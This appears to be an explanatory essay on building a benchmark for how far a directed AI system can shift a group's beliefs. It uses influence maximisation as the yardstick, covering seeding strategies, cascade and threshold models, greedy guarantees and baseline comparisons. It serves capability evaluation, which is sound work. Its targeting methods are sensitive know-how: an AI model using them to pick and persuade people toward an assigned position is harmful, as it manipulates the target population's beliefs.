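# Measuring whether an AI system can shift a group's beliefs, with influence maximisation and seeding as the yardstick

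## What the test has to measure

Influence maximisation is the problem of choosing which few people in a social network to approach so that an idea, product or habit spreads as widely as possible. Researchers call these people *seeds*, and a rule for picking them (at random, say, or by number of friends) a *seeding strategy*. The problem comes from marketing but isn't specific to products, and it bears on the newer question of whether an AI system can shift a group's beliefs.

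Language models can write persuasive messages, hold long conversations and carry out multi-step plans. A company or a government could give such a system a goal, such as winning a town over to a new bypass, and let it decide how to pursue that goal and carry out the work. An AI system with an explicit goal of this kind is a *directed AI system*, and the people whose beliefs it tries to move are the *target population*. The test has to measure how far the target population moves towards the intended position because of the system.

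The test has to separate a campaign's effect from changes that would have happened anyway, because groups change their minds without any help. Nasim and Fay (2026), in *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, let networks of thirty language-model agents discuss eight claims with no campaign. The average stance still shifted by up to 0.15 in either direction on a scale from −1 to +1. This unprompted movement is called *drift*. A *no-campaign run*, with the same group, network and topic but no persuader, measures it. The campaign's effect is the difference between the results of the campaign run and the no-campaign run.

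### Why a test on one person cannot answer the question

The usual persuasion test has two parties. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), for example, a sender tries to persuade a receiver of a claim, and the result is how much the receiver's belief changes after reading the message. This works well for measuring a message's effect on its reader, but problems arise when extending the test to a group.

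The largest experiment on this gap was about voting. In *Social influence and political mobilization*, Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) randomly varied which Facebook users got voting messages on the day of the 2012 US presidential election, and matched about 15 million users to public voting records. The messages raised a recipient's chance of voting by 0.24 percentage points (95% interval 0.03 to 0.44). Each close friend who received the banner version added another 0.10 points, and people had about five close friends. In total, that is about 90,000 extra votes from recipients and 180,000 from their friends. A test on isolated individuals would have missed two thirds of the effect. It might have missed more, because recipients also saw that their friends had voted, so the estimate of the direct effect includes some peer influence.

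Santoro, Assaf and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the direct and indirect effects of elite influence on public opinion*, give a reason not to multiply every one-person result by three. They gave members of student organisations arguments for either government or private investment in space, and between rounds showed each member the survey answers of three friends. The arguments shifted the views of the people who read them, but the researchers found no evidence that they also shifted the views of those people's friends. The study could have missed a modest effect, because the analysis included only 248 people and friends saw one another's answers but not the reasons behind them. The two experiments together leave a very wide range for how much persuasion passes from person to person, and the result for one reader doesn't tell us where in that range a given group will fall.

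Who talks to whom also matters. In *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), a lone AI persuader moved 22–52% of the other agents its way in the most densely connected network and 69–83% in sparser ones, depending on the underlying model. Each agent's starting belief also depended on its place in the network, so density may not explain the whole difference. The test also has to track beliefs over time, because a shift that reverses within days looks the same as a lasting one if beliefs are measured only once, soon after they change.

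### Seven people and their ties

Seven households share a building and must decide whether to replace the gas boiler with a heat pump. Anna talks to Bert, Carla and Dirk. Bert and Carla also talk to each other. Dirk talks to Elsa, and Elsa talks to Frank and Greta. Each person is a *node*, and each pair who talk is joined by an *edge*, or tie. A person's *degree* is the number of ties they have. Anna and Elsa have degree three, Bert, Carla and Dirk have degree two, and Frank and Greta have degree one. Ties run both ways in this example, but they can also be directed. In *Viral Marketing and the Diffusion of Trends on Social Networks*, Wortman (2008) uses a directed edge from one person to another to mean that the first influences the second, without implying that the second influences the first.

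Suppose a persuader who favours the heat pump can visit two people, both of whom are sure to agree, and anyone who agrees has a one-in-two chance of convincing each neighbour. If the seeds are Anna and Bert, an average of 3.75 people end up in favour, including the seeds. If they are Anna and Elsa, the average is 5. This expected number is the *spread* of a seed set S, written σ(S). Anna and Bert do worse because they mostly talk to the same people. Elsa with Carla (or with Bert) gives 5.03, slightly more than Anna and Elsa, the two best-connected people, because Anna has a good chance of hearing the case from both sides of the building without a visit.

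The persuader's messages to Elsa have a *direct effect* on her. If Elsa then wins over Frank, the change in Frank is a *relayed effect*, which the persuader caused through someone else. Epidemiologists make a similar distinction for vaccines, which can protect people who never had the injection. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* sets out Hudgens and Halloran's definitions. Their direct effect is the difference in outcomes between vaccinated and unvaccinated people at the same level of coverage. Their indirect effect is the difference for unvaccinated people between two levels of coverage, and their overall effect is the difference for the typical person between those two levels.

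The overall effect is the one the measurement question is after. Let α be the share of the group that the persuader contacts, picked by chance. Let R be how far the uncontacted people move, compared with a no-campaign run, and let D be how much further the contacted people move. Then the average shift in the group is

α(D + R) + (1 − α)R = αD + R.

If a persuader reaches one person in ten and shifts each by an extra 10 points on a 100-point scale, its messages add one point to the group average. If everyone also moves two points through talk with neighbours, that talk adds twice as much as the messages. A one-person test measures D at best. When the persuader selects its contacts deliberately instead of at random, the gap between contacted and uncontacted people no longer isolates the message's effect, because the two sets of people may have differed from the start.

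### Hearing, believing, saying and acting

So far "coming round" has meant several different things. Greta can hear the case for the heat pump, believe it, say so at the residents' meeting, and vote for the heat pump. She can do most of these without the others. For example, she might repeat the argument to mock it, or vote with her neighbours to keep the peace. Studies of influence often measure one of the four and report it as another.

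These outcomes do not change by the same amount. In an earlier Facebook experiment, on the 2010 congressional elections, a message showing users which friends had voted beat a plain reminder by 2 percentage points on clicks of an "I voted" button. By National Geographic's account, it raised the share who looked for polling information by 0.26 points and the share who voted by 0.39. Using button clicks to measure turnout would have overstated the change about fivefold. None of these figures measures belief. People can become more likely to vote without changing their opinion about anything on the ballot, and perhaps this was true of most of those the message affected.

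Public statements can also understate influence. In *Belief Cascades*, only 0.18% of messages from agents whose measured stance had moved stated a reversal of view, though 12.4% showed some softening. In *TeleTwin* (2026), a simulation of Telegram channels run by language models, a count of forwards would have shown almost no influence. Ordinary channels forwarded a campaign's posts at most five times in a run, but in the same runs they wrote dozens of their own posts restating its story within a day of seeing it.

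A test of whether an AI system can shift beliefs therefore has to measure belief separately, preferably in private, as well as what people say and do. Nasim and Fay's simulation did not allow for this, because a single written opinion served as both an agent's belief and its public post.

### From opinion leaders to an optimisation problem

The idea that a few people carry influence to the rest is older than network science. In 1944 Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet published *The People's Choice*, a study of how voters make up their minds. According to *Influencers, Backfire Effects and the Power of the Periphery* (Centola, 2020), they found that broadcasts directly reached only a small fraction of people, perhaps 5%, and that these "opinion leaders" passed the content on to friends and family. In 1955 Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld published *Personal Influence*, based largely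 on a study of 800 women in Decatur, Illinois. Their opinion leaders were people likely to influence those immediately around them, such as a well-informed sister-in-law, rather than celebrities or officials. *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957) reviewed the follow-up studies and concluded that they largely supported the hypothesis.

The hypothesis did not explain how someone who sways the people around her could set off a change across a town. Watts and Dodds (2007) later tested that step by simulation in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, comparing cascades started by the most influential 10% with those started by average people. Under most of the conditions they tried, the influential were only modestly more important, and large cascades depended on a critical mass of easily influenced people. Their models are simplified, as they acknowledge, and in some conditions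 the influential did matter a great deal. Still, the result makes it harder to design a test, because in a network where it hardly matters whom one contacts, a system that chooses very well will get much the same results as one that chooses at random.

In 2001, Domingos and Richardson brought the problem from sociology into computation with *Mining the Network Value of Customers*. Direct marketers at the time decided whom to approach by the profit they expected from each customer alone. Domingos and Richardson added the customer's *network value*, the profit expected from the people she leads to buy, directly or through others. A customer whose own purchases would never repay a discount might still be worth approaching because she would lead her friends to buy. Marketing to another customer might waste money because her friends would persuade her anyway. They judged a marketing plan by its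 lift, the expected profit with the plan minus the expected profit with no marketing. Comparing a campaign with a no-campaign run uses the same subtraction.

They tried this on EachMovie, a film recommendation site with 2.8 million ratings from about 73,000 users. The site suited them because they knew how its users influenced one another, which was through the recommendation formula. Two of their choices matter for a test of belief. They assumed that people rated a film if and only if they had bought it, which treats rating and buying as one outcome. They also treated people's response to marketing as something to measure beforehand, ideally by approaching random users and recording what they did. Richardson and Domingos's 2002 follow-up, *Mining Knowledge-Sharing Sites for Viral Marketing*, reduced the computation needed and moved to sites where customers review products for one another.

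Most later work builds on the version that Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos published in 2003, in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*. They dropped profit from the problem and fixed the number of seeds at k. Each person is either active, meaning an adopter, or inactive, and activity spreads along ties according to a stated rule. The task is to find the k people whose activation gives the largest σ(S), the expected number of people active at the end. Finding the best set is computationally intractable in general, but Kempe and colleagues proved that a simple greedy procedure, which adds one seed at a time, achieves at least about 63% of the largest possible σ(S).

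### What a benchmark needs, and how much of it this supplies

A benchmark needs a fixed task, so that every system works with the same population, network, topic, target position, number of contacts and length of time. It needs a baseline, which the no-campaign run provides. It also needs a reference for good performance, because a shift of four points means little without knowing how large a shift was possible. Finally, it needs a score that places the system's result between the baseline and the reference. Influence maximisation is attractive because it offers a reference worked out in advance, with a proof of how far that reference can fall short of the best possible result under the model's assumptions.

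There appears to be no standard benchmark that combines these elements for group belief. Existing simulations mostly leave out the choice of whom to approach. In *Belief Cascades*, the lone persuader always occupied the most-followed position in the network. Nasim and Fay drew the recipients of each message at random and fixed the spending schedule before the run. These designs are sensible for studying other questions, but they can't show whether an AI system is good at choosing whom to approach.

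A directed AI system's effect on a group depends on three abilities: choosing people, persuading them, and adapting as it learns who has changed their mind. The total number of people persuaded doesn't separate these. In the seven-household example, suppose people can now turn the persuader down, though a neighbour can still win them over later. A system that visits Anna and Elsa and convinces each with probability 0.6 ends with 3.3 people in favour on average. One that visits Anna and Bert, the poorer pair, but convinces each with probability 0.8 ends with 3.4. The scores are almost equal, although the first system is weaker at persuading people and the second is weaker at choosing them.

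Influence maximisation is about choosing which people to target, and it takes the rest as given. In the basic version, a seed becomes active because the planner picked it, and the planner already knows the probability that one person will convince another. The model doesn't include messages, so it can't show the effect of writing a better one. The planner also picks every seed at the start, people who adopt never change back, and nothing learned along the way alters the plan. Kempe and colleagues relax some of these assumptions later in the paper, allowing for marketing that works only some of the time and for adopters who lapse. Even then, how people respond to each kind of marketing is an input to the calculation. When an AI system writes its own arguments, that response is one of the things the test has to measure.

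## Computing the best spread the network model allows

Finding the seed set with the largest σ(S) requires a rule for how activity passes from person to person. Kempe and colleagues used two such rules, and most later algorithms use one of them.

### Two rules for passing an idea on

In the *independent cascade model*, every edge from one person to another has a probability. At the start, only the seeds are active. Anyone who becomes active gets one chance, at the next step, to activate each neighbour who is still inactive, and succeeds with the probability on the edge to that neighbour. The process stops at the first step in which nobody new becomes active. The seven-household example used this rule, with a probability of 0.5 on every tie.

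In the *linear threshold model*, each person gives her neighbours weights that add up to at most 1. Before the process starts, she draws a threshold at random between 0 and 1. She becomes active once the combined weight of her active neighbours reaches that threshold. Suppose Bert gives Anna and Carla a weight of 0.5 each. If his threshold is 0.3, either of them is enough to convince him, but if it is 0.8, he needs both. The thresholds are the only random part of the process.

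Neither model can represent someone who comes halfway round (models of graded belief can, and a later section covers them).

### Adding one seed at a time

In a smaller example network, person A can influence people 1 to 4, B can influence people 2 to 5, and C can influence people 6 to 8. Every edge succeeds with probability 0.5, and the eight numbered people influence nobody. The planner may choose two seeds from the eleven people.

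| Seeds | Expected number active, seeds included |
|---|---|
| A and B | 2 + 0.5 + (3 × 0.75) + 0.5 = 5.25 |
| A and C | 2 + (4 × 0.5) + (3 × 0.5) = 5.5 |
| A random pair, on average | 2.89 |

A and B have the most ties, but they share three contacts. Person 2 hears from both and is persuaded with probability 0.75, which is less than twice the 0.5 that either would achieve alone. C has fewer ties, but nobody else reaches her contacts.

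Two properties of σ matter here. It is *monotone*, which means that adding a seed never lowers the spread. It is also *submodular*, which means that a seed adds less, or at least no more, when the planner has already chosen others. In symbols, if the set S is contained in the set T, then for any person v outside T

σ(S ∪ {v}) − σ(S) ≥ σ(T ∪ {v}) − σ(T).

B adds 3 to an empty seed set but only 2.25 once A is in it. C adds 2.5 in both cases.

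The greedy algorithm uses nothing but these gains:

1. Start with an empty seed set S.
2. For each person v outside S, simulate the spread from S and v together many times, and take the average number of active people as the estimate of σ(S ∪ {v}).
3. Add the person with the highest estimate to S.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until S has k members.

In the small network, A and B tie in the first round with 3 each. If greedy takes A, it takes C in the second round, because C adds 2.5 and B adds 2.25. It ends with A and C, and no other pair does better.

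Step 2 needs simulation because exact calculation is rarely feasible. Chen, Wang and Wang (2010) proved in *Scalable Influence Maximization for Prevalent Viral Marketing in Large-Scale Social Networks* that computing σ exactly under independent cascades is #P-hard, so no efficient method is known. Kempe and colleagues simulated 10,000 cascades for every seed set and found that 300,000 or more gave results of comparable quality. *Exact Computation of Influence Spread by Binary Decision Diagrams* (2017) gives an exact method for small networks. On a network of 107 edges, an estimate from ten million simulated cascades differed from the exact spread by roughly 0.001, which is too little to matter in a persuasion test.

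### Why greedy achieves at least 63% of the optimum

Under independent cascades, whether A would convince person 1 is like the toss of a weighted coin. Tossing that coin before the process begins, instead of when A makes the attempt, does not change the outcome. So the first step of the proof is to toss the coins for all edges in advance, call the successful edges *live*, and delete the rest. A person then ends up active exactly when a path of live edges leads to her from some seed.

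For any fixed result of the coin tosses, spread is the number of people the seeds can reach. A new seed adds only the people it can reach that no earlier seed could. That number never rises as the set of earlier seeds grows, so returns diminish for every possible result of the tosses. σ is the average spread over all those results, and averaging preserves diminishing returns.

For the linear threshold model, the argument needs an extra step in which each person selects at most one incoming edge as live. They choose each neighbour's edge with probability equal to that neighbour's weight, and no edge with the remaining probability. Kempe and colleagues proved that reachability along these live edges gives the same distribution of final outcomes as the threshold process, and the rest of the argument carries over.

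The 63% guarantee follows from diminishing returns by a 1978 result of Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher on submodular functions in general. Suppose the best possible k seeds achieve a spread of OPT, and greedy has so far chosen a set S with spread σ(S). Adding all k of the best seeds to S would bring the spread to at least OPT. Because returns diminish, the separate gains from adding each of those k people to S must sum to at least the shortfall, OPT − σ(S). At least one of them therefore offers a gain of at least 1/k of the shortfall. Greedy takes the largest gain available, so each round closes at least 1/k of the remaining shortfall. After k rounds the shortfall is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ × OPT, which is always below OPT/e, or about 37% of OPT, so greedy achieves at least a 1 − 1/e share, or about 63%. Simulation error lowers this guarantee by a small amount ε, which the planner can make arbitrarily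 small by running more simulations.

With only two seeds, the same formula guarantees 75%. For large k, no efficient algorithm can be expected to guarantee more than 1 − 1/e on all directed networks, because doing so is NP-hard. Seddighin (2026), in *Maximizing Social Influence in Almost Linear Time*, notes that Khanna and Lucier exceeded this bound on undirected networks.

The guarantee still holds under some changes that a test would need. The planner can weight people so that only members of the target population count, and can count only those who become active within a fixed number of steps, to match the length of the test. *Efficient Algorithms for Influence Maximization in General Models and Observed Cascades* (Spaeh, Haris and colleagues, 2026) describes a much broader extension. Kempe and colleagues conjectured that σ is submodular whenever each person responds to her active neighbours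 with diminishing returns, and Mossel and Roch proved it in 2007. The result covers any rule in which a friend's support adds no more as the third than it would have as the first. It does not cover complex contagion, where a person needs reinforcement from several contacts before she becomes active.

### The experiment on physicists

Kempe and colleagues tested the greedy algorithm on a co-authorship network of 10,748 high-energy physics researchers, with ties between about 53,000 pairs. They compared it with choosing the researchers with the most ties, choosing the most central (those with the shortest average distance to everybody else), and choosing at random. With up to 30 seeds under linear thresholds, the greedy algorithm outperformed choosing the best-connected researchers by about 18% and choosing the most central by over 40%. Many of the best-connected physicists wrote papers with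 one another, so seeding all of them was wasteful.

The results changed with the assumed strength of influence. When each joint paper gave a 1% chance of passing activity on, a seed activated only about three other people on average, and random choice lagged less than it had under linear thresholds. At 10%, a single well-chosen seed activated almost a quarter of the network. Adding more well-connected or central seeds then activated hardly anyone else, because the first seed had probably reached them already. Random choice overtook both strategies beyond 12 seeds because it sometimes picked people in parts of the network that the first cascade had missed. Greedy selection continued to gain, but slowly.

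The 18% is not a forecast for a real campaign, because the experiment involved no actual persuasion and the researchers set the influence probabilities themselves. Greedy also had an advantage, because the experiment graded its seeds using the same process it had used to choose them. The experiment does show how much the value of good targeting depends on how readily the idea spreads. Random choice can also narrow the gap by using a few extra seeds, which is one reason to include it among the comparisons in the next section.

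### Faster algorithms

The plain greedy algorithm is slow. Choosing 30 seeds from the 10,748 physicists takes about 320,000 estimates of spread. Each estimate requires 10,000 simulated cascades, so the total is about 3.2 billion.

*Lazy evaluation* avoids most of this work by exploiting diminishing returns. A person's gain can only shrink as the seed set grows, so her gain from an earlier round is an upper limit on her gain now. The algorithm sorts people by their last known gain and recalculates only the top person's. If she is still at the top afterwards, she becomes the next seed. In the small network, after choosing A, the algorithm recalculates B's gain, which falls from 3 to 2.25, then C's, which stays at 2.5, and chooses C. It can ignore the eight numbered people because none of them had a gain above 1 to begin with. Leskovec and colleagues introduced this method in 2007, and Chen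 and colleagues credit it with speedups of up to 700 times. Even so, in 2010 it took hours to choose 50 seeds in a network of 15,000 people.

The larger advance was to work backwards from one person picked at random. The method tosses the coins for the edges that lead to her, then for the edges that lead to anyone who would have activated her, and so on. The resulting *reverse-reachable set* contains everyone who would have activated her, directly or through others, in that run of the coins. The probability that a seed set S includes at least one member of a random reverse-reachable set is exactly σ(S)/n, where n is the number of people in the network. In the small network, A and C together have a spread of 5.5 out of 11, so half of all such sets contain at least one of them.

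Reverse-reachable sets make influence maximisation a simpler task. The algorithm draws many of these sets, chooses the person who appears in the most, discards the sets that contain her, and repeats. It uses the same collection of sets to judge every candidate, so it does not need to simulate each candidate's spread separately. Borgs, Brautbar, Chayes and Lucier introduced the method in *Maximizing Social Influence in Nearly Optimal Time* (2012) and showed that it keeps the 1 − 1/e guarantee, less a small error. Later algorithms such as TIM, IMM and OPIM made it practical for large networks.

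Until 2026, the theoretical bounds on running time grew in proportion to the number of seeds, because the sample had to be large enough to judge every possible seed set accurately at once. Seddighin removed that factor, so the running time grows almost in line with the size of the network alone. Zhang (2026), in *Budget-Independent Influence Maximization in Nearly Linear Time*, reached the same result independently, developing the ideas and proofs with the AI model GPT-6 Astra. Zhang's algorithm reserves a small share of the seed positions for randomly drawn people and stops each backward search as soon as it meets one of them. For a test on a few hundred or a few thousand people, though, computing time had stopped being an obstacle well before this, and the hard part is knowing the network.

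### A reference that others can beat

The greedy algorithm does not always find the best seeds. In the seven-household building, it picks Anna first, because she has the largest spread on her own (3.25), and then Elsa. It misses the better pair, Elsa and Carla, because it never removes a seed it has picked. A directed AI system that chose Elsa and Carla would score slightly above the reference without any error in the measurement.

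The guarantee does limit how far above the reference anyone can get within the model. Greedy achieves at least 63.2% of the optimum, so the optimum is at most greedy's spread divided by 0.632. If greedy's seeds reach 500 people, no seed set of the same size can reach more than about 791. That range is too wide to be much use in scoring. *Data-dependent Evaluations for Budgeted Submodular Maximization* (Zhang, Tang and Tang, 2026) gives a tighter limit based on the particular network. For any seed set S, the optimum cannot exceed σ(S) plus the most that another k seeds could add, where k is the full budget. Because of diminishing returns, that addition is at most the sum of the k largest individual gains. Starting from an empty set in the small network, the two largest gains are 3 and 3, so the optimum is at most 6, whereas the general two-seed guarantee only puts it below 7.34. Different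 starting sets give different limits, and the planner can use the lowest.

In *Instance Specific Approximations for Submodular Maximization*, Balkanski, Qian and Singer (2021) calculated limits of this kind for eight problems using real data. The greedy algorithm almost always achieved at least 85% of the optimum, and often more than 95%. For a sample of 1,045 YouTube users, they computed the optimum itself, and greedy achieved more than 99% of it. Their two influence problems counted only the seeds' immediate neighbours, so the results are weak evidence about longer cascades. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) studies cascades on synthetic directed trees where the optimum is computable, and greedy came very close to it there too.

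Seeds may also take different amounts of effort to recruit, for example if one person takes twenty messages to approach and another takes two. Plain greedy then has no guarantee, and the version modified for this case is guaranteed to reach only about 43% of the optimum. In practice the modified version seems to do much better. *Revisiting Modified Greedy Algorithm for Monotone Submodular Maximization with a Knapsack Constraint* (2020) applied it to two problems, one of them viral marketing, and usually put it above 90% of the optimum.

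*Limitations of Greed* (2020) constructs networks on which greedy does as badly as the theory permits. These networks contain decoys, the first of which reaches slightly more people than any of the right seeds, so greedy chooses it. That decoy reaches a few of the people each right seed would have converted, so each right seed now adds slightly fewer new converts than the second decoy. Greedy chooses the second decoy, and the pattern repeats until the budget runs out. Real social networks are unlikely to have this structure by accident, and I know of no reason to expect it in a test population.

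Algorithms written by AI pose a more practical challenge. *Network World Models as Environments for Algorithm Design on Complex Systems* (Alagharu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that writes seeding algorithms, tests them on a learned simulator of the network, and revises them. On a network of 116,893 users of the news site Digg, with 5% of users as seeds and independent cascades, the agent's algorithm reached 45.8% of the network, OPIM 41.6% and IMM 36.0%. OPIM and IMM both run greedy on reverse-reachable sets, so the difference between them probably comes from sampling and settings, and some of the agent's lead may too. On a network of 1,589 scientists, the agent's algorithm led IMM by only half a percentage point (25.3% against 24.8%). Still, a directed AI system that can write and run code could develop its own seeding algorithm this way during a test, so the scoring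 has to allow for results above the reference.

For a small group, the planner can avoid the problem by checking every possible seed set. A group of 30 people has only 4,060 sets of three, but a group of 1,000 has about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten, far too many to check. More efficient exact methods help up to a point. *TipTop* (2017) presents almost exact solutions for very large networks and proposes them as a benchmark for other algorithms, while *Efficient presolving methods for the influence maximization problem* (2021) still describes exact algorithms as inefficient on large networks. Finding the true optimum remains NP-hard even on some trees, although *Exact Greedy Influence Maximization in Linear Time on Bounded-Treewidth Graphs* (2026) gives a way to run greedy without simulation on tree-like networks.

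The test should compare how far the seed sets spread a belief, not which people are in them, whichever method supplies the reference. *Influence maximization in noisy networks* (2018) found that many different seed sets come close to the optimum, so a system that picks none of the greedy algorithm's seeds may have chosen just as well.

### Fixed thresholds

The 63% guarantee depends on thresholds being random and unknown. Suppose instead that Greta is certain to adopt once two of her friends have, and certain not to before then. Seeding one friend wins over only that friend, but seeding a second wins over that second friend and Greta. The second seed adds more than the first, so returns no longer diminish. Greedy selection counts only each seed's immediate gain, so it leaves out the first seed's contribution to winning over Greta.

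Kempe and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed in general to come within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the optimum, for any ε above zero. Their proof uses a small group of people and a very large crowd, where each member of the crowd adopts once everyone in the small group has, and not before. Finding seeds that win over the whole group amounts to the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. Any choice of seeds is within a factor of n of the optimum, because a seed reaches at least herself and nobody can reach more than n people, so the theorem rules out almost any improvement on that trivial guarantee.

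This result applies to the worst case, and greedy may still do well on a particular network with fixed thresholds. But the planner loses the guarantee that made greedy attractive as a yardstick. A later section reviews field evidence on how often beliefs spread this way.

### Guessed probabilities and missing ties

Even a model with the right form needs parameter values. Kempe and colleagues chose these values for convenience, and many later experiments do the same. The choice can change which seeds are best. In the small network, if C's edges succeed with a probability below about 0.42 while A's and B's stay at 0.5, the best pair changes from A and C to A and B.

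One way to avoid guessing probabilities is to use records of past behaviour. Spaeh and colleagues study a version of the problem that starts from recorded cascades, such as logs of who passed on which story to whom. Their algorithm treats each record as a separate network and looks for the seeds that would have reached the most people on average across all of them. The records need to reflect influence, however, and two friends who post the same story may have read the same newspaper. Records about one topic may also be a poor guide to another.

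Missing ties are harder to deal with. In *Non-robustness of diffusion estimates on networks with measurement error*, Chandrasekhar, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2024) proved that, as a network grows, forecasts made from an almost complete map of it can fall far below the true spread, even if the share of missing links shrinks towards zero. Most recorded ties are local, so the forecast has the idea spreading outwards from the seed through neighbouring areas. A single unrecorded tie can carry the idea to a distant area where nobody has heard it, and it spreads afresh from there. The result applies after the first few steps and before the idea has reached nearly everyone, which is also when a test of limited length is likely to take its measurements.

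Better data collection may not help much. In this model, even a fairly large follow-up survey would probably find none of the missing links, because there are so few of them. A small mistake about who the first seed was can also change which people the idea reaches, even when the map of the network is perfect.

A computed σ is a risky pass mark for a test on people because it leaves out any spread along unrecorded ties. If this makes the forecast too low, a system with ordinary targeting will seem to beat the optimum. It is safer to contact the people greedy selects in a comparable group and measure the spread, since unrecorded ties can then carry messages in both groups. The recorded network still affects which people greedy selects, but the standard is a measured result instead of a forecast. In a simulated population the designer knows every tie, so the problem arises only if the designer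 hides some.

### Choosing seeds for the worst case

Robust influence maximisation is the main way to handle uncertainty about probabilities. In one version, *Robust Influence Maximization* (2016), the planner gives each edge a range of possible probabilities instead of a single value. A seed set's *robust ratio* is its spread divided by the best achievable spread, calculated with the probabilities in those ranges that make the ratio smallest. The algorithm looks for a seed set that makes this ratio as large as possible.

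Suppose the probability on C's edges could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. At 0.3, A and C reach 4.9 people, which is 0.93 of the 5.25 that A and B would reach. At 0.7, A and B reach 5.25 people, which is 0.86 of the 6.1 that A and C would reach. A and C are the safer choice because their worst ratio is higher, although A and B reach more people at 0.3.

He and Kempe, in a paper also called *Robust Influence Maximization* (2016), tested whether this caution makes a practical difference. They took networks with estimated probabilities, including one of 500 nodes based on how phrases spread online, and varied the uncertainty around each estimate. Their robust algorithm clearly outperformed simpler uses of the greedy algorithm when the uncertainty was as large as the estimates, but its advantage was less clear when the uncertainty was smaller. The high-uncertainty case seems more realistic for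 a test where nobody has measured how strongly group members influence one another.

Robust methods protect only against the errors that the planner allows for. Giving every recorded tie a range of probabilities doesn't account for ties missing from the network data, or for people who need to hear an idea from several friends when the model assumes that one is enough.

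## Choosing what to compare the AI's targets with

If a directed AI system reaches 300 people from ten seeds, it may have chosen the seeds well, or almost any ten people in that network might have reached as many. Comparing the result with the greedy reference doesn't distinguish these cases, because that reference marks only the upper end of the scale. The test also needs simpler seeding strategies, run on the same network with the same number of seeds.

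### Five strategies, from no information to all of it

| Strategy | What the planner must know | What it means if the AI system does better |
|---|---|---|
| Random people | Who belongs to the group | Its choices beat having no plan |
| Random friends of random people | One friend's name per seed | It does more than find sociable people cheaply |
| The best-connected people | Everyone's number of ties | It uses something besides popularity, such as the overlap between seeds |
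| People whom others nominate | Survey answers about who is popular or influential | It finds useful people whom the group doesn't point to |
| Greedy | Every tie and its strength | It has beaten a near-optimal plan, or the network model is wrong |

The second strategy works because sociable people appear on many friendship lists. In the seven-household building, the average household has 2 ties. If we pick a household at random and then pick one of its neighbours at random, that neighbour has 2.48 ties on average, because this procedure often selects Anna or Elsa. *Friendship paradoxes in networks* (2026), a review of this effect, describes a related protocol that follows random chains of contacts through a mobile phone network. The 50 seeds chosen by this protocol reached 51% more devices than 50 random seeds when each contact passed the message on with probability 0.005. The advantage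 fell to 37% at a probability of 0.01 and 14% at 0.05.

How hard it is to beat a strategy of choosing the best-connected people depends on the network. Hsiao and Christakis (2026), in *The Influence “Paradox”*, argue that targeting these people helps less as ties concentrate around them. Their followers then have few ties to one another, so a follower who needs encouragement from several friends doesn't get it. Even a system that beats this strategy may choose targets far worse than the best possible ones. *Control of Complex Social Systems via Committed Minorities and Opinion Broadcast* (2026) looked for a small committed group that could steer everyone else in a network from Malawi. Adding people in order of centrality took 35.7% of the network, while a search algorithm found a group of 23%.

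Asking people for nominations is easier than counting ties. Hsiao and Christakis describe health programmes that ask participants to name popular people, which avoids mapping the network. The answers may also reflect trust, which a count of ties misses. Nomination is therefore a good comparison for an AI system that has read the group's conversations and may have picked up the same knowledge.

A comparison is fair only if both sides have similar information. A system that sees only a membership list shouldn't have to match greedy selection on a full network map, and a system that can run trial spreads should be compared with a method that can run them too. *Seeding with Costly Network Information* (Eckles, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2019) describes such a method. The algorithm seeds one random person, records who ends up adopting, and repeats this many times without seeing the ties. People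 who appear in many of the outcomes make good seeds. On a Facebook network of 41,536 people at the University of Pennsylvania, about 200 trial spreads were enough to match greedy selection on the whole network. Running that many trials is easy in a simulated population but impossible in a real town.

### When a few more random seeds do as well

Choosing seeds well often gains little in the independent cascade model. Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2025), in *Just a Few Seeds More*, proved that across a broad range of random networks, either seeding a few more people at random spreads the idea further than the best possible choice of seeds, or even the best choice doesn't spread it far.

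The 2018 draft of the paper explains the first case with a star-shaped network, in which one person in the centre has ties to a large number n of others, who have no other ties. Each tie passes the idea on with probability 0.5. The best single seed is the person in the centre, who convinces about n/2 people. A random seed is almost certainly one of the outer people. Half the time she convinces the centre, who then convinces about n/2 people, and otherwise the idea stops with her. A random seed therefore convinces about n/4 people on average, which is half the optimum.

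Now add more random seeds. With x of them, the centre remains unconvinced only if all x fail, so the expected spread is about

(n/2) × (1 − (1/2)ˣ).

On a star network, two random seeds achieve 75% of the optimum and three achieve 87.5%. Six random seeds, five more than the optimum uses, exceed 97% of what the single best seed achieves (the formula gives 98.4%). Random seeding does this well because everyone else in a star is tied to the central person, so each seed has a route to her. This is true even though a star looks like the network where targeting should matter most, since one person holds every tie.

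The general argument uses the live edges from the previous section (the ties whose coin toss succeeds), which divide the network into clusters. A seed convinces everyone in her cluster and nobody else. In a large random network where people have more than one live tie on average, one giant cluster holds a fixed share of the population and all the others are tiny. The best seeds convince the giant cluster and a few tiny ones. Random seeds also convince the giant cluster if at least one of them is in it. At an average of 1.5 live ties, the giant cluster holds about 58% of people, so seven random seeds all fall outside it only about 0.2% of the time.

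If the average is 1 or less, there is no giant cluster. The share of the population that a planner can reach then shrinks towards zero as the network grows, even if the planner knows the result of every coin toss.

These are limit results, but Akbarpour and colleagues also ran simulations on networks of ordinary size. In a random network of 1,000 people with an average of 1.5 live ties each, seven random seeds came within 5% of the reach of five seeds chosen with advance knowledge of which ties would be live, which no real planner has. On a Facebook network of nearly 4,000 people with a transmission probability of 5%, ten random seeds reached more people than eleven chosen for their central position. As with the physicists, many of the central people were redundant.

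Akbarpour and colleagues note an important exception to this result. If people adopt only after several of their friends have, random seeding with a few extra seeds does badly, because random seeds rarely share a friend. The result may still hold if enough people need only one friend to have adopted.

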